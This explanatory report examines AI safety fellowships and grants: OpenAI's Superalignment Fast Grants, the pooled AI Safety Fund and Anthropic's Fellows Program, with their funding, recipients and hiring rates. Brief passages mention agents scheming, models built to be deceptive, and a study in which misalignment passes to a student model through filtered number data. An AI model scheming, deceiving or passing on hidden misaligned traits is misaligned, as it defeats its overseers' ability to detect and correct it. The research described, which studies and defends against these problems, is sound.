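# Frontier lab fellowships, residencies and mentoring as routes into AI safety research

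## What these programmes are and how to tell whether they build the field

Through frontier lab fellowships, residencies and mentoring schemes, AI companies fund, host or supervise people who want to do AI safety research. Most of these programmes last a few months and end with a paper or some other finished project. In *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a guide for people with no contacts in the field, Larkin (2026) calls mentored research programmes the most common route from outside into a research role. The companies also hire from these programmes, so a single programme can train researchers for the wider field, serve as a long job interview, or do both.

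### Why newcomers need a programme at all

In most sciences a beginner learns research by taking a doctorate under a supervisor, but AI safety has few places to do this. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of the field's employers posted on the forum LessWrong, lists sixteen active university groups doing technical work, with about 130 people in total. Seven of the groups have five people or fewer. The list is surely incomplete, but a student at a typical university is unlikely to find an AI safety supervisor there.

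Experiments on AI models also cost money. A researcher may need to rent computing power to retrain a model or run thousands of test conversations. MATS, a nonprofit that matches new safety researchers with mentors, budgets more each week for a participant's computing than for their stipend, according to Larkin. Some projects need things that companies don't sell, such as access to an unreleased model or a version without safety filters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of experts grade AI companies, notes that outside researchers often lack the access or funding for their most valuable work, and gives this as a reason for labs to support them. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, names scarce specialists and limited access to advanced models as possible reasons why too little research gets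 done, but did not measure either.

A small safety team with few senior people cannot spare them to supervise beginners, so it prefers to hire applicants who can already run a project. Applicants usually show this with a finished piece of research and a reference from someone the team trusts, and a newcomer without a mentor has trouble getting either.

A fellowship, meaning a fixed-term, paid research place with a mentor, can supply both. The mentor is a researcher who proposes or approves the fellow's project and supervises it. Many programmes require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications, but they are still hard to get into. Larkin cites a May 2026 estimate that the selective full-time ones accept between 3% and 10% of applicants, and part-time remote ones closer to 20%. Fellowships therefore make it easier to enter the field for those they admit, while everyone else meets the barrier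 earlier, when they apply. Some bootcamps of a few weeks now serve mainly to prepare people for these applications.

### Who counts as independent

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The relevant labs here are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute compared nine AI companies and found that these three had mentoring schemes for outside safety researchers. It found no formal scheme at the other six, which included Meta and xAI.

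Safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to find or limit the harm they could do. It includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them) and tests for dangerous abilities. Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work, which people can dispute. The Future of Life Institute's count of the companies' safety papers includes work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It excludes capabilities work and papers on hallucination (when a model states falsehoods with confidence), though researchers trying to make chatbots more truthful could reasonably object to the second exclusion.

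The independent field consists of safety researchers who don't work for a frontier lab. They work at nonprofits, universities, government institutes and other firms, or on their own. Outsiders can usually check whether someone meets this definition. But researchers who meet it may still depend on labs, because a nonprofit may rely on lab funding, study lab models and use lab staff as mentors.

Labs help fund independent research even when a government runs the programme. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body, created a fund for independent research called the Alignment Project, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to it. Labs also provide access to their models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gives outside safety researchers credits to use its models, usually worth $1,000, and reserves deeper access for what it calls "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing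 partnerships". A researcher at a nonprofit could therefore study a lab's model using the lab's credits, under a mentor from the lab, and still count as independent by this definition, because it considers only who employs the researcher and not whether the project depends on the lab's goodwill.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, from September 2025, is the most detailed public count of the field. It estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one), with about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

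Its table of technical employers lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Together, these 85 people make up about one in seven of the technical safety researchers it counts. By these numbers, the UK AI Security Institute was the largest single employer, with 50.

The lab figures are probably the weakest part. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* based its figure for each organisation on the team page, LinkedIn and published research, followed by what it calls "an intuitive guess". For the labs, it counted teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and the author conceded that the result might be too low. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that the estimates for past years rose with each revision and inferred that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low, which would put the technical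 field at between 900 and 1,200 people. A reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that dozens of organisations were missing, so the count outside the labs is uncertain as well.

A newer estimate covers only the labs. Olson (2026) wrote in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary of the column, puts their number at roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI.

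OpenAI had 15 safety researchers in one count and about 200 safety staff in another, six months apart. Hiring is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, and the counts more likely used different definitions. Safety staff at a lab may work on the current product, for instance by blocking attempts to trick a chatbot into giving forbidden answers, or they may do longer-range research on systems that do not exist yet. A narrow count includes only the second group, and Mentat notes that the column's category is undefined. An older figure fits this explanation. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) and that only about 16 remained. That is one former employee's recollection, but it is very close to the count of 15.

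There is no good estimate of how the technical field divides between the labs and everyone else. The narrow count of 85 people in the labs, against roughly 520 outside, gives the labs about a seventh of the field. Using the broad count of 373 raises their share to around two fifths, but this probably overstates it because the outside figure still uses a narrow definition. The companies could clear this up, but when the Future of Life Institute asked them for the approximate number of technical staff on each safety research team, OpenAI and Anthropic both named their teams without giving headcounts.

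Whatever the true split, the numbers are small enough for a single programme to matter. If 20 new researchers all found work outside the labs, they would raise the outside figure of 520 by about 4%.

### Three designs and four questions

The programmes come in three basic designs. With a grant to outsiders, the lab funds researchers who stay at their university or nonprofit or continue to work independently. In a fellowship run by the lab, newcomers spend a fixed term on a project supervised by the lab's researchers. In a nonprofit programme with lab mentors, an independent organisation recruits and supports the fellows, and lab employees supervise some of them.

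Real cases mix these. A lab can pay for a fellowship and leave the recruiting and the desks to a nonprofit such as Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for safety researchers in Berkeley. Labs have also begun to offer residencies, which are fixed-term research places too, but usually for experienced people who work closely with the lab's staff. The name of a programme therefore tells an applicant or a funder rather little. Four questions tell more:

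- Who pays the participant, and who employs them? The two can differ, since a lab can fund a place while another body holds the contract. The contract may decide who owns the work and who has to approve its publication.
- Who selects? A lab that chooses its own fellows has reason to look for future colleagues. A nonprofit can give a place to someone who plans to return to a university or a ministry, although it still has to find a mentor willing to take that person.
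- Who chooses the research question? Sometimes the fellow does, but often the mentor proposes a list and the fellow picks from it.
- Where do people go next? One programme can feed very different employers. Alumni of the 2025 programmes at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, went on to Google DeepMind and to the US Senate, among other places, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*.

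A beginner usually does well to work on a topic a mentor understands, but letting mentors set the topic can narrow the field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) looks at AI safety and ethics research with human participants, such as studies of how people use AI systems. It describes mentorship as a significant form of gatekeeping over methods. Junior researchers who want to do such studies often face discouragement from supervisors and have trouble finding collaborators, and some have had to hide their interest altogether. The paper credits existing safety fellowships, at nonprofits and in industry, with training junior researchers effectively, but finds that they reproduce the field's narrow range of methods. This problem applies to mentors in general, not just those at labs, but where most mentors come from two or three companies, the range of topics is likely to follow what those companies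 find useful.

### What a programme can produce, and two rates

A programme can produce trained people, published research and new organisations, and it may do well on one and badly on another. One fellow might write a paper that others build on and then take an ordinary software job, while another might learn a great deal from a failed project and spend a career in the field. Papers are the easiest of the three to count, but counting them is a poor way to tell whether the field has gained a researcher.

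New organisations matter because they employ the next round of people and, in time, supply mentors. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists thirty technical employers founded in 2023 or later. The average active organisation on its list of technical employers has about nine staff, so one successful founder can create more jobs than the single one a fellow fills by joining an existing team.

When programme organisers and critics debate how well programmes supply the field with trained people, they mostly argue over two figures. The conversion rate is the share of a lab programme's participants whom that lab later hires. The placement rate is the share who later work in safety research for any employer, including the lab.

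Suppose a lab has a cohort of 20 fellows. It offers jobs to ten of them, and eight accept and join its safety teams. The two who decline, along with six others, go to safety work at nonprofits, universities and a government institute. The remaining four leave the field. The conversion rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. (The share who received an offer is a more flattering 50%.) The placement rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Now suppose that in a second cohort of 20, the lab hires 16 fellows for safety work and the other four leave the field.

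| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the lab's safety teams | 8 | 16 |
| Went to safety work in the independent field | 8 | 0 |
| Left safety research | 4 | 4 |
| Conversion rate | 40% | 80% |
| Placement rate | 80% | 80% |

The second programme has high placement and conversion rates, but none of its fellows go to the independent field. Its placement rate is the same as the first programme's because the lab's own hires count towards it, so a reader who sees only "80% of our fellows now work in AI safety" cannot tell the two programmes apart. The conversion rate can also exceed the placement rate, because a fellow whom the lab hires for capabilities research counts towards conversion but not placement. Neither rate measures the programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme, since some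 of those 16 people might have found safety jobs anyway.

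## OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants: money without a job attached

In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered outside researchers $10 million for work on keeping AI systems safe once they are far more capable than the people supervising them. OpenAI called this problem superalignment and had formed a team to solve it that July. Under the terms in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and OpenAI wrote that it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field".

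OpenAI closed applications on 18 February 2024 and had promised an answer within four weeks. It aimed to pay within a month of preliminary approval, so a successful applicant could have had the money by mid-April. Project grants ran for one to two years, according to a listing by UTS, an Australian university.

OpenAI asked grantees for little more than a short email every quarter, and expected them to make their results public. It would generally treat money for a university as a gift, and it capped overhead, the share a university takes for buildings and administration, at 10% of direct costs. It hoped to pay graduate students their computing money directly, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to spend it. OpenAI attached no job to the grants and assigned no mentors, even to the graduate fellows, but it planned to invite grantees to a Slack workspace with its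 researchers and to arrange office hours.

### The research OpenAI asked for

OpenAI gave priority to three research directions. One was interpretability, which it hoped might lead to an AI lie detector. Another was scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, for instance when a model has written a million lines of code that nobody can properly check. The third was weak-to-strong generalization, which concerns whether a capable model can learn the right behaviour from a weaker supervisor. OpenAI was also open to other topics, such as honesty, robustness to attack and whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer.

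That same month, the Superalignment team published its first paper on weak-to-strong generalization, a new research direction. The team had no superhuman model to supervise, so it used existing models as a stand-in. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) describes the set-up. A small language model represents the human, and a large one represents the superhuman system. The small model labels a set of examples, with some errors. Researchers train the large model on those labels, then check whether it reproduces the errors or outperforms the small model. In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-4 trained with a GPT-2-level teacher performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than its teacher but well below its own full ability. OpenAI conceded that the stand-in is imperfect, because future models may imitate human errors more easily than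 GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's, and it invited others to work on fixing this.

A grant call like this influences research mainly when people apply. Applicants chose their own questions, but they knew which topics OpenAI wanted, and it advised them to explain why their plan mattered for the alignment of artificial general intelligence. A professor who already studied how models learn from unreliable labels had an obvious reason to recast that work as weak-to-strong generalization. Universities could also run the experiments, which need only two models of different sizes and no access to a lab's unreleased systems. OpenAI had much less influence once it had paid out the money. Its remaining influence came mainly from some multi-year grants, which it planned to pay in yearly instalments after a light review of progress.

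Research on the topic did grow quickly. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026) cites several theoretical and experimental papers on it, along with OpenAI's original posts. It is unclear how much of this growth the grants caused. OpenAI had also given the field a new problem and a simple way to study it, which might have attracted many researchers even without grants.

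### Who received the money

OpenAI seems never to have published a list of winners or a report on what they achieved, and its pages on the programme do not give the number of applicants. The best public record of recipients is the 2024 tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which has to list its larger grants to American organisations. The *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, signed in November 2025, lists fourteen "Superalignment Research Grants" to thirteen institutions.

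| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two grants) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
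| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| Total | $4,927,000 |

All of this money went to the independent field, with about 95% going to universities and the rest to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group known for its open models. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together received nearly two fifths of the total. Most of the recipients are large research universities, which suggests the grants mainly reached people who already had a secure place to work. That could still help beginners, because a professor who uses a grant to move into the subject can take on students.

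The list covers just under half of the $10 million. The nonprofit declared that it made no grants above $5,000 to individuals or foreign organisations in 2024, so any winners in those groups must have received their money from another part of OpenAI or in another year. The list therefore omits most or all of the graduate fellows. Cornell and Pennsylvania each received exactly $150,000, the value of one fellowship, but the return does not show whether either payment was for a student.

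It is also unclear how much of the money was OpenAI's. A commenter under a post by Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, while OpenAI handled the publicity and administration. The tax return is consistent with this, since the nonprofit took in $5.02 million in contributions in 2023 and only $4,433 in 2024, the year it paid out the $4.93 million. Schmidt's half may have passed through the nonprofit while OpenAI's half took another route, but this is a guess because the return does not identify the donors. Some of the $10 million was not new money. OpenAI had planned more than $2 million in prizes and moved that sum into the Fast Grants, according to a note beside *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk by Collin Burns of the Superalignment team.

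### What one grant paid for

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2024), Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan explained mathematically when a strong model can learn from a weaker one. They credited partial support from an OpenAI "Superalignment Fast" grant. Lang and Sontag were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Vijayaraghavan was at Northwestern University. Neither university appears in the tax return, which confirms that its list is incomplete.

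The paper is very close to what OpenAI had asked for. Its authors also look at least partly like the newcomers OpenAI hoped to attract, since Lang and Sontag had earlier worked on extracting information from clinical notes with language models. But the paper came out only about two months after OpenAI was due to announce its decisions, so the work had probably begun before the grant arrived. The authors also credited three awards from the US National Science Foundation and a graduate fellowship from another funder. They might well have written this paper without the grant. It may have mattered more for what they did next, but the acknowledgements can't show whether it did.

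Even less is known about the graduate fellows. There is no public list of their names, so outsiders cannot calculate how many stayed in safety research or how many later took jobs at a lab. OpenAI should be able to make at least a partial count, because it asked every grantee for quarterly updates and a final write-up.

### After OpenAI dissolved the team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, about two months after it was due to decide on the grants. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both contributed to the grants announcement, left the company that month. OpenAI later also dissolved its team on readiness for artificial general intelligence, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026).

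OpenAI's tax return shows that it paid at least $4.93 million in Superalignment grants during 2024. The return does not give the months, so some payments may have gone out before the team ended. It also does not show what happened to later instalments of the multi-year grants, which were most at risk because they depended on somebody at OpenAI reviewing the work.

Neither OpenAI nor the grantees seem to have said publicly whether the Slack workspace and office hours continued. These were the closest thing the programme had to mentoring, though grantees could continue their research without them. Many of the researchers best placed to give advice had belonged to the team, so grantees probably lost some of this contact even if they kept all their funding.

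OpenAI had hoped to continue the graduate fellowship if the first year went well, but no second round followed. A lack of money probably wasn't the reason, since OpenAI valued its nonprofit's stake in the company at $130 billion in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI has since funded outside research in other ways, including the Safety Fellowship it announced in April 2026. It also contributes to a shared fund for the UK government's Alignment Project, but others choose the recipients. By OpenAI's figures, it supplies about £5.6 million of more than £27 million, or roughly a fifth. In the first round, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 after review by outside experts and a moderation board. The projects extend to economics and cognitive science, well beyond the topics OpenAI listed first in 2023.

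Schmidt's philanthropy also continued in March 2025, when Schmidt Sciences launched its own $10 million programme for AI safety research, with 27 projects (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). A researcher who entered the field on a Fast Grant could therefore apply elsewhere, but needed a new proposal and had no guarantee of funding.

### A fund shared between companies

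At the time of the Fast Grants, OpenAI was also paying into the AI Safety Fund, a pooled fund of more than $10 million that dates from late 2023. The fund's backers were the four founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. OpenAI's nonprofit reported a $1 million grant for the fund in 2024, about a fifth of what it spent that year on Superalignment grants.

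The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. It announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum then took over running the fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists eleven recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who had received more than $5 million between them. It describes the review as rigorous but does not name the reviewers.

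The fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools. These projects address dangers a company might have to manage in its current products, while much of the Superalignment agenda concerned systems that did not exist yet. The fund also supported several private firms, whereas all the Superalignment grants in the tax return went to universities and a nonprofit.

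Pooling protects grantees if any one company changes its mind. Had OpenAI lost interest in the AI Safety Fund, three other companies and several philanthropies would still have backed it. A single lab also has a harder time rewarding or punishing a particular research group. Pooling gives less protection against preferences that the labs share, and an organisation they founded has run the fund since 2025. Pooling also did not make the fund permanent. This cohort took about half of the money and an earlier one had already received grants, so little can be left. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

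### What the design offers a newcomer

A Fast Grant gave researchers more freedom than a place inside a lab. Grantees kept their employers and colleagues and were expected to publish. OpenAI did not work alongside them every day, so it could not easily use the programme as a long job interview. It could still get to know promising people through their applications and over Slack, and the published terms did not bar it from hiring them later.

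The grants were least suited to people new to research. Applicants had to describe a concrete project and explain why it mattered, which is hard for someone who has never had a mentor in the field, and the grants did not provide one. Individuals could apply without an institution, but the public record does not show how many succeeded.

The fellowship's short term was a problem even for students who had university backing. An American doctorate usually takes five years or more, so a student who used the one-year fellowship to move into alignment in the spring of 2024 would have needed other funding by the following spring. By then, the team that set up the fellowship had been gone for almost a year.

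## The Anthropic Fellows Program: how it works and whom Anthropic hires

In December 2024 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Fellows Program for people who wanted to move into safety research. The programme pays fellows to work full-time on a project for several months, with Anthropic researchers as mentors. At the launch Anthropic named fourteen potential mentors, including Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Anthropic was looking for mid-career engineers and other technical people, including some who had never worked on AI safety, whereas most of the known Fast Grants had gone to universities.

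Anthropic described the pilot as a way to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". Over the previous year its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and the company had found that supporting such collaborators could "speed up progress towards our AI safety priorities". It also argued that the problems ahead called for a broader pool of researchers. Anthropic therefore wanted the program both to help with its own research and to enlarge the field. A fellow who took a job at Anthropic would have served both aims, and the company announced no target for how many should work elsewhere after the program.

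### How the terms have changed

Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people in the first cohort. By autumn 2026 more than 200 had taken part, according to Anthropic's call for applications to the January 2027 cohort. That is about a third of the number of people counted in technical AI safety in September 2025, so the programme matters for the whole field even if many fellows later leave the field.

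Anthropic changed the length and the pay along the way.

| | First cohort (March 2025) | October 2025 cohort | 2026 cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | About 2 months, with a possible 4 more | 4 months, with a possible extension |
| Weekly stipend in the US | $2,100 | $2,100 | $3,850 |
| Research budget per fellow | About $10,000 a month | About $15,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
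| Where fellows could work | US or UK, elsewhere case by case | US, UK or Canada | US, UK or Canada |

The October 2025 terms were the riskiest for fellows. Anthropic decided whether to grant the extra four months based on how well the collaboration was going, so someone who had left a job for the fellowship might have needed a new one by Christmas. The later four-month term is shorter than the pilot, but fellows know from the start how much time they can count on.

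The stipend rose by more than 80% between the 2025 and 2026 cohorts. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, an article on the technology careers site Built In, put the four-month total at a little over $65,000. Computing adds about $60,000, which brings the cost of each fellow to roughly $125,000 before benefits, desks and the mentors' time. OpenAI's graduate fellowship had offered students a one-year stipend of $75,000. At Anthropic's current rates, 80 fellows cost about $10 million, as much as all of the Fast Grants combined.

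Pay may be going up again. Anthropic is offering $4,615 a week to fellows who join its economics and policy workstream in January 2027.

Safety fellows now share the programme with other groups. For 2026, Anthropic added a security fellowship on the same terms, and by April that year it had opened more workstreams, some for capabilities research.

### Getting in

Applicants for the 2026 cohorts used a form run by Constellation, which also managed the interviews. Anthropic described the process as an application and reference check, then technical assessments and interviews, then a research discussion. In its listing for the October 2025 cohort, Anthropic had set out the stages in more detail:

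1. The applicant sent in a form with the names of referees.
2. The applicant took a 90-minute coding test in Python, which involved reorganising code and adapting it to new requirements. Meanwhile, Anthropic collected written feedback from the referees.
3. An interviewer set 55 minutes of further coding, without any machine learning.
4. In the final round, the applicant spent 15 minutes discussing research ideas with a team lead from Alignment Science, one of Anthropic's safety teams. There was also a research project to do at home in five hours, followed by a 30-minute review. Anthropic phoned the referees during this stage.

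The timed parts add up to just over eight hours. Applicants had to get through nearly two and a half hours of coding before they discussed research with anyone, so a slow programmer with good ideas was likely to be eliminated early. Anthropic planned to make all its offers by early October, about seven weeks after the deadline.

Anthropic does not ask for a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers, and it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. It wanted referees who could describe what the applicant was like to work with. A former manager at a software company could do that, so applicants without contacts in the field did not need a well-known safety researcher to vouch for them. Applicants must still meet the coding standard. Anthropic does not publish how many people apply or how many it turns away.

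For the security fellowship, Anthropic looked for somewhat different experience, such as testing systems by trying to break into them or earning rewards for reporting software flaws. It also valued willingness to do unglamorous work.

Immigration rules exclude some people who could pass the tests. Fellows must be in the US, the UK or Canada during the programme, and must already have permission to work there or obtain it themselves. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, although it does for permanent staff. Immigration may therefore be less of an obstacle for a strong candidate in India or Nigeria who applies for a permanent job at Anthropic than for one who applies for the fellowship, even though the fellowship requires less experience.

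### Who employs the fellows

Anthropic pays for the fellowship but does not employ the fellows. It said so at the launch, and it wrote in its October 2025 listing that an unnamed "third-party talent partner" would employ fellows in the US. American fellows could get health insurance and a retirement plan through this arrangement.

No frontier lab employs the fellows, so they count as part of the independent field during the fellowship. A large cohort could therefore make that field look bigger for four months without adding anyone permanently.

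Anthropic doesn't specify in its job listings who owns a fellow's code or who must approve a paper, so an applicant who hopes to continue the project elsewhere would be wise to ask before signing.

Fellows work mainly from shared offices in Berkeley and London, where mentors visit them, though Anthropic also accepts remote fellows. Constellation runs the Berkeley office. When the program launched, Anthropic promised that its shared workspaces would also host safety researchers from other organisations. A fellow working remotely from Ontario would probably have fewer chances to meet them.

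### From a pitch to a paper

Anthropic's researchers propose the projects. The duties in Anthropic's September 2025 job advert for a programme lead included collecting these proposals, getting feedback on them and coordinating the choice of the best ones. Mentors then pitch their ideas to the fellows, who choose a project and shape it with the mentor. Anthropic has already limited their choice to work that fits its research priorities.

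For safety fellows, those priorities fall into five areas. The first two, interpretability and scalable oversight, were also on OpenAI's list for the Fast Grants. The third covers robustness to attack and AI control, meaning ways to keep a system from doing harm in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. The fourth uses "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it. The fifth is AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally. Most published projects fit these areas, though at least one critic has argued that two of the early papers were not safety research.

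At the launch, Anthropic promised weekly research meetings and regular contact over Slack. It named about as many potential mentors as the number of fellows it planned to take. In July 2026 it published a partial list of thirteen mentors for the safety workstream. Since Anthropic does not publish the size of each cohort, outsiders cannot tell whether fellows now get as much of a mentor's time as they did in the pilot.

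Fellows mostly use open models, whose weights anyone can download, and public interfaces, through which anyone can pay to use a company's models. Every project in the first cohort worked this way. This rule makes it easier for outsiders to check the results, and fellows learn on tools they could also use at a nonprofit or a university. But most fellows get little practice with unreleased models or a company's internal systems. The programme therefore does more to relieve the shortage of mentors and computing money than the shortage of access to those models and systems.

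The fellowship should end with something public, usually a paper, and Anthropic originally hoped every fellow would be first or joint first author of one. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) from only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made this a key part of its safeguards for some of its more capable models. Security fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain. The agents also found two flaws nobody had reported before. Two other projects produced a finding and a set of tools that people outside Anthropic can readily use.

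### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues studied whether one AI model can pass a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to that trait. Their mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who does not work there. The programme's little-known use of outside mentors means that a fellow can finish with a reference from someone at another organisation.

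The experiment starts with a "teacher" model that has a trait such as a preference for owls. The teacher generates sequences of numbers, and the researchers train a "student" model on them. The student then also prefers owls, although the training sequences contained only numbers. Anthropic reports that misalignment can spread in the same way and that rigorous filtering of the data does not prevent it. The effect appears only when the teacher and the student started as copies of the same base model.

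That last condition is the best clue to why this happens. Imitating the teacher's output, whatever the subject, probably pulls a closely related student towards the teacher's internal settings, so the student picks up the trait too. If the numbers instead contained a coded message about owls, a different model should also be able to learn it.

AI developers often train new models on text that older models wrote. They may filter that text for harmful content first, but such a filter would not catch a trait carried by ordinary-looking numbers. A developer can reduce this risk on its own by using a teacher built on a different base model, or by testing the teacher for bad traits before using its output. The experiment used a harmless trait, a taste for owls, and does not show how often companies pass on worse traits by accident.

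### Open-source circuit tracing

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked on interpretability, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. They released software for drawing attribution graphs, which are diagrams of some of the internal steps that lead a model to a particular output. The graphs consist largely of features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that researchers can often connect with a concept.

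Suppose someone asks a model which currency people use in Kyoto, and it answers "yen". The graph might show a feature for Kyoto activating one for Japan, which raises the chance of "yen". This would suggest that the model identified the country first, but the graph alone does not prove it. With the fellows' software, a researcher can weaken the Japan feature and run the model again. If the answer changes, the explanation is much more plausible. If it stays the same, the model probably reached the answer another way.

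The tools work only on certain models, and Anthropic describes the graphs as a partial account of what happens inside a model. Still, a doctoral student with no contacts at a lab can trace a supported model, annotate the graph and test an idea about it. That benefits independent research regardless of where Hanna and Piotrowski went to work afterwards.

### A recruiting route for Anthropic

In August 2025 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher and another of the mentors named at the launch, wrote that the Fellows Program, together with MATS, was probably the company's main recruiting route for safety roles. Hubinger told people who wanted to do safety research at Anthropic that the fellowship was very likely their best chance. The post was meant to attract applicants a week before the deadline, so Hubinger had a reason to play up the chances of being hired.

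In an advertisement for a programme lead published the following month, Anthropic wrote that the Fellows Program and similar programmes had recently led to most of the Alignment Science team's new hires and most of its research papers. This supports the claim, though it covers only one team and does not separate the Fellows Program from the others. It suggests that by late 2025 the team was relying on fellows for much of its research and recruitment.

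The company had also changed what it looked for in applicants. At the launch, it wanted people who were keen to do safety research full-time after the fellowship, without specifying for whom. The listing for October 2025 added that a good candidate "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", and Anthropic kept this wording for 2026. Anthropic lists this interest as a sign of a good fit, so the wording does not rule out someone who plans to return to a university or join a government institute. It may still deter such people, or tempt them to keep quiet about their plans.

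A fellowship helps Anthropic decide whom to hire. A few hours of interview tests can show whether someone codes well and has sensible ideas, but over four months a mentor also sees how the person copes when an experiment fails and whether they finish what they start. The fellow learns about Anthropic too, and can leave at the end without resigning from a permanent job. Anthropic has never guaranteed anyone a job offer.

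### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Anthropic has published several figures on what happens to fellows. They look alike but do not all measure the same thing.

| Published | Joined Anthropic | Received a full-time offer | Produced papers or published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over 40% of the first cohort | – | Over 80% of the first cohort |
| January 2026 | – | Over 40% in previous cohorts | Over 80% in previous cohorts |
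| July 2026 | – | 25–50% in previous cohorts | Over 80% in one earlier cohort |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 35% from past cohorts | – | Over 65% of fellows |

Anthropic said in December 2025 that over 40% of the first cohort had joined the company. If that cohort had the planned 10 to 15 members, at least five to seven of them joined. One person more or less would have changed the rate by seven to ten percentage points, so the rate is weak evidence of what to expect from a programme many times that size.

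A month later, Anthropic gave the same figure, "over 40%", for fellows who had received an offer. Both statements could be true if nearly everyone with an offer accepted it, or if the January figure also included the second cohort. Whoever wrote the listing may also not have distinguished carefully between an offer and a hire. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to apply, because the offer rate is a better guide to their chances, while the hiring rate also depends on how many fellows wanted the job.

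In March 2026 Anthropic still gave the share of fellows who received offers as over 40%, but by April it had changed this to 25–50%. Anthropic (2026) repeated the new range in its July listing for safety fellows. The range probably runs from the cohort with the lowest offer rate to the one with the highest, although Anthropic does not explain it. If so, three quarters of the fellows in some cohort finished without an offer, so applicants have reason to take the lower end seriously.

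The autumn figure is again a conversion rate. More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety. If at most half of all past fellows had received an offer, at least 70% of those with offers accepted. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different months and may cover different cohorts. But it suggests that most fellows who were offered a job took it, as one might expect, since Anthropic had asked for people who wanted to stay.

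Anthropic reports that it has hired 35% of fellows from past cohorts and that 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Multiplying these figures to get 70 hires would be unreliable, because the 200 includes people in cohorts that the 35% doesn't cover. Anthropic published both figures ahead of an application deadline of 18 October 2026. Fellows who had begun a four-month term on 20 July still had about a month left at the deadline, and another cohort was due to start in late September. Some people in the most recent finished cohort may also have been waiting for a decision.

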